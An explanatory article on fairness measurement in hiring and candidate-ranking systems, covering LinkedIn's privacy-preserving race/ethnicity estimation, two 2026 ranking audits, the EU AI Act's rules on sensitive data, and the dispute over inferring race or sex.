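LinkedIn, whose search engine ranks job candidates for recruiters, infers race and ethnicity for its own fairness measurements because too few members report theirs voluntarily for the company to rely on those answers alone. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), by Badrinarayanan, Osoba and colleagues at LinkedIn, describes a method that combines the sparse survey answers with BISG. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), by Osoba, He and colleagues, reports on the method's use in production.

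The method gives each US member a probability for each of six racial and ethnic categories, and never assigns anyone to a single category. Analysts use the results to compare how a system performs for different groups. Three techniques protect members' privacy:

- Secure two-party computation lets two parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other what they hold.
- Additive homomorphic encryption makes it possible to add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them.
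- Differential privacy adds random noise to results, so that they reveal very little about whether any one person was in the data.

The noise reduces precision, mostly for small groups. Noise with a standard deviation of ten people, for example, would hardly affect a count of 5,000 but would make a count of 20 very unreliable. This matters for rankings because the top 10 or 50 places may contain only a few members of a group.

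The privacy techniques also don't correct errors in the probabilities. Osoba and colleagues leave calibration to future work. Calibration would mean making sure that, for instance, about 70% of the members given a 0.7 probability of being Black are Black. Until LinkedIn does this, it will be hard to tell how far its estimates are from the truth. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can understate a gap when analysts use them as weights.

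### Two audits of candidate rankings in 2026

Outside researchers don't have access to LinkedIn's survey, so Behzad, Devic and colleagues had to infer the gender and race of the people in the results when they wrote their 2026 audit, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They collected rankings for a wide range of occupations and examined how each group's positions changed over time. Some groups' positions were less stable than others'. Most ranking metrics cannot detect this kind of disadvantage because they use only a single snapshot.

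Behzad and colleagues list noisy demographic inference among the limitations of their audit. Random labelling errors would hide part of the difference in stability. But if people with sparse profiles are both harder to classify and more likely to move around in the results, the audit could overstate or understate the difference.

The other audit needs no labels because it uses invented candidates. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of them at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, had language models write 100 neutral résumés for five jobs. The models then made variants that signaled a protected characteristic (sex or gender, age, place of residence, language or disability) but left the qualifications unchanged. A ranking program scored each résumé by its similarity to the job description, and the researchers compared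 each variant with its original.

The variants' scores and their chances of making the shortlist stayed within the researchers' tolerances. Two other measures, the average number of places a candidate moved and a standard measure of ranking quality, gave borderline results. But one of the borderline results came from the neutral baseline, which contained no demographic signal, so such a result is weak evidence of bias. The average number of places moved also ignores direction, so it can be high even if as many people move up as down.

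The design works well for detecting whether a program reacts to the signal itself. Like the earlier test with paired résumés, it can't measure whether real women or older people get a fair share of exposure. The test also used a typical ranking program, not a commercial product in use.

### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, systems that evaluate job candidates are high-risk. Article 10(5), as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include racial origin, ethnic origin and health, but not sex or age.

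The permission applies only if the provider establishes that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. A company that could answer its question with invented résumés would therefore find it hard to justify collecting applicants' ethnicity. It would have a stronger case if it wanted to measure the exposure of real groups, which it cannot do with synthetic candidates. The provider must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

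In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to companies that use AI systems as well as those that provide them, and to systems that are not high-risk. Auditors should therefore check which version is in force. Both versions make it lawful to process the data but don't oblige applicants to disclose it.

### The dispute over inferring race or sex

The main argument for inference is that nobody can correct discrimination they cannot detect. *The Missing Link*, a study of company workforces, argues that the data needed to detect possible discrimination at particular companies is not public. It therefore predicts race, ethnicity and gender from the names and pictures on LinkedIn profiles. Without inference, outsiders would have to depend on companies to examine themselves. Even a company that wants to check its own rankings may lack answers from most users. Jaenich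 and colleagues expect most people to hesitate to disclose such sensitive information.

Critics of inference object on grounds of privacy, consent and misclassification. A person who leaves the race question blank may have done so deliberately, and an inferred label overrides that choice. Inferred labels can also leak, or a company can use them for something other than an audit. Errors are most common among some of the people an audit should protect, such as women who have taken the surname of a husband of another race. Software that sorts everyone into women and men misclassifies anyone who is neither.

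LinkedIn's method largely resolves the privacy objection, since it produces group results without labeling any individual. It helps less with misclassification, because wrong probabilities still distort the results. The consent objection remains, since members who never reported their race still contribute to the estimates.

New York's ban on inferred data respects applicants' choice not to answer, but the resulting audit may omit most of them. A better compromise might be to allow inference only for group totals, require auditors to publish the inference error rates, and keep those results separate from results based on self-reported data.

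Experts consulted for Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* agreed that carefully collecting demographic data helps identify harm to groups, but warned that collecting and analysing it securely and privately is not enough to deal with algorithmic bias. New York's law has the same limitation, since it allows an employer to keep using a tool after publishing a very low impact ratio.
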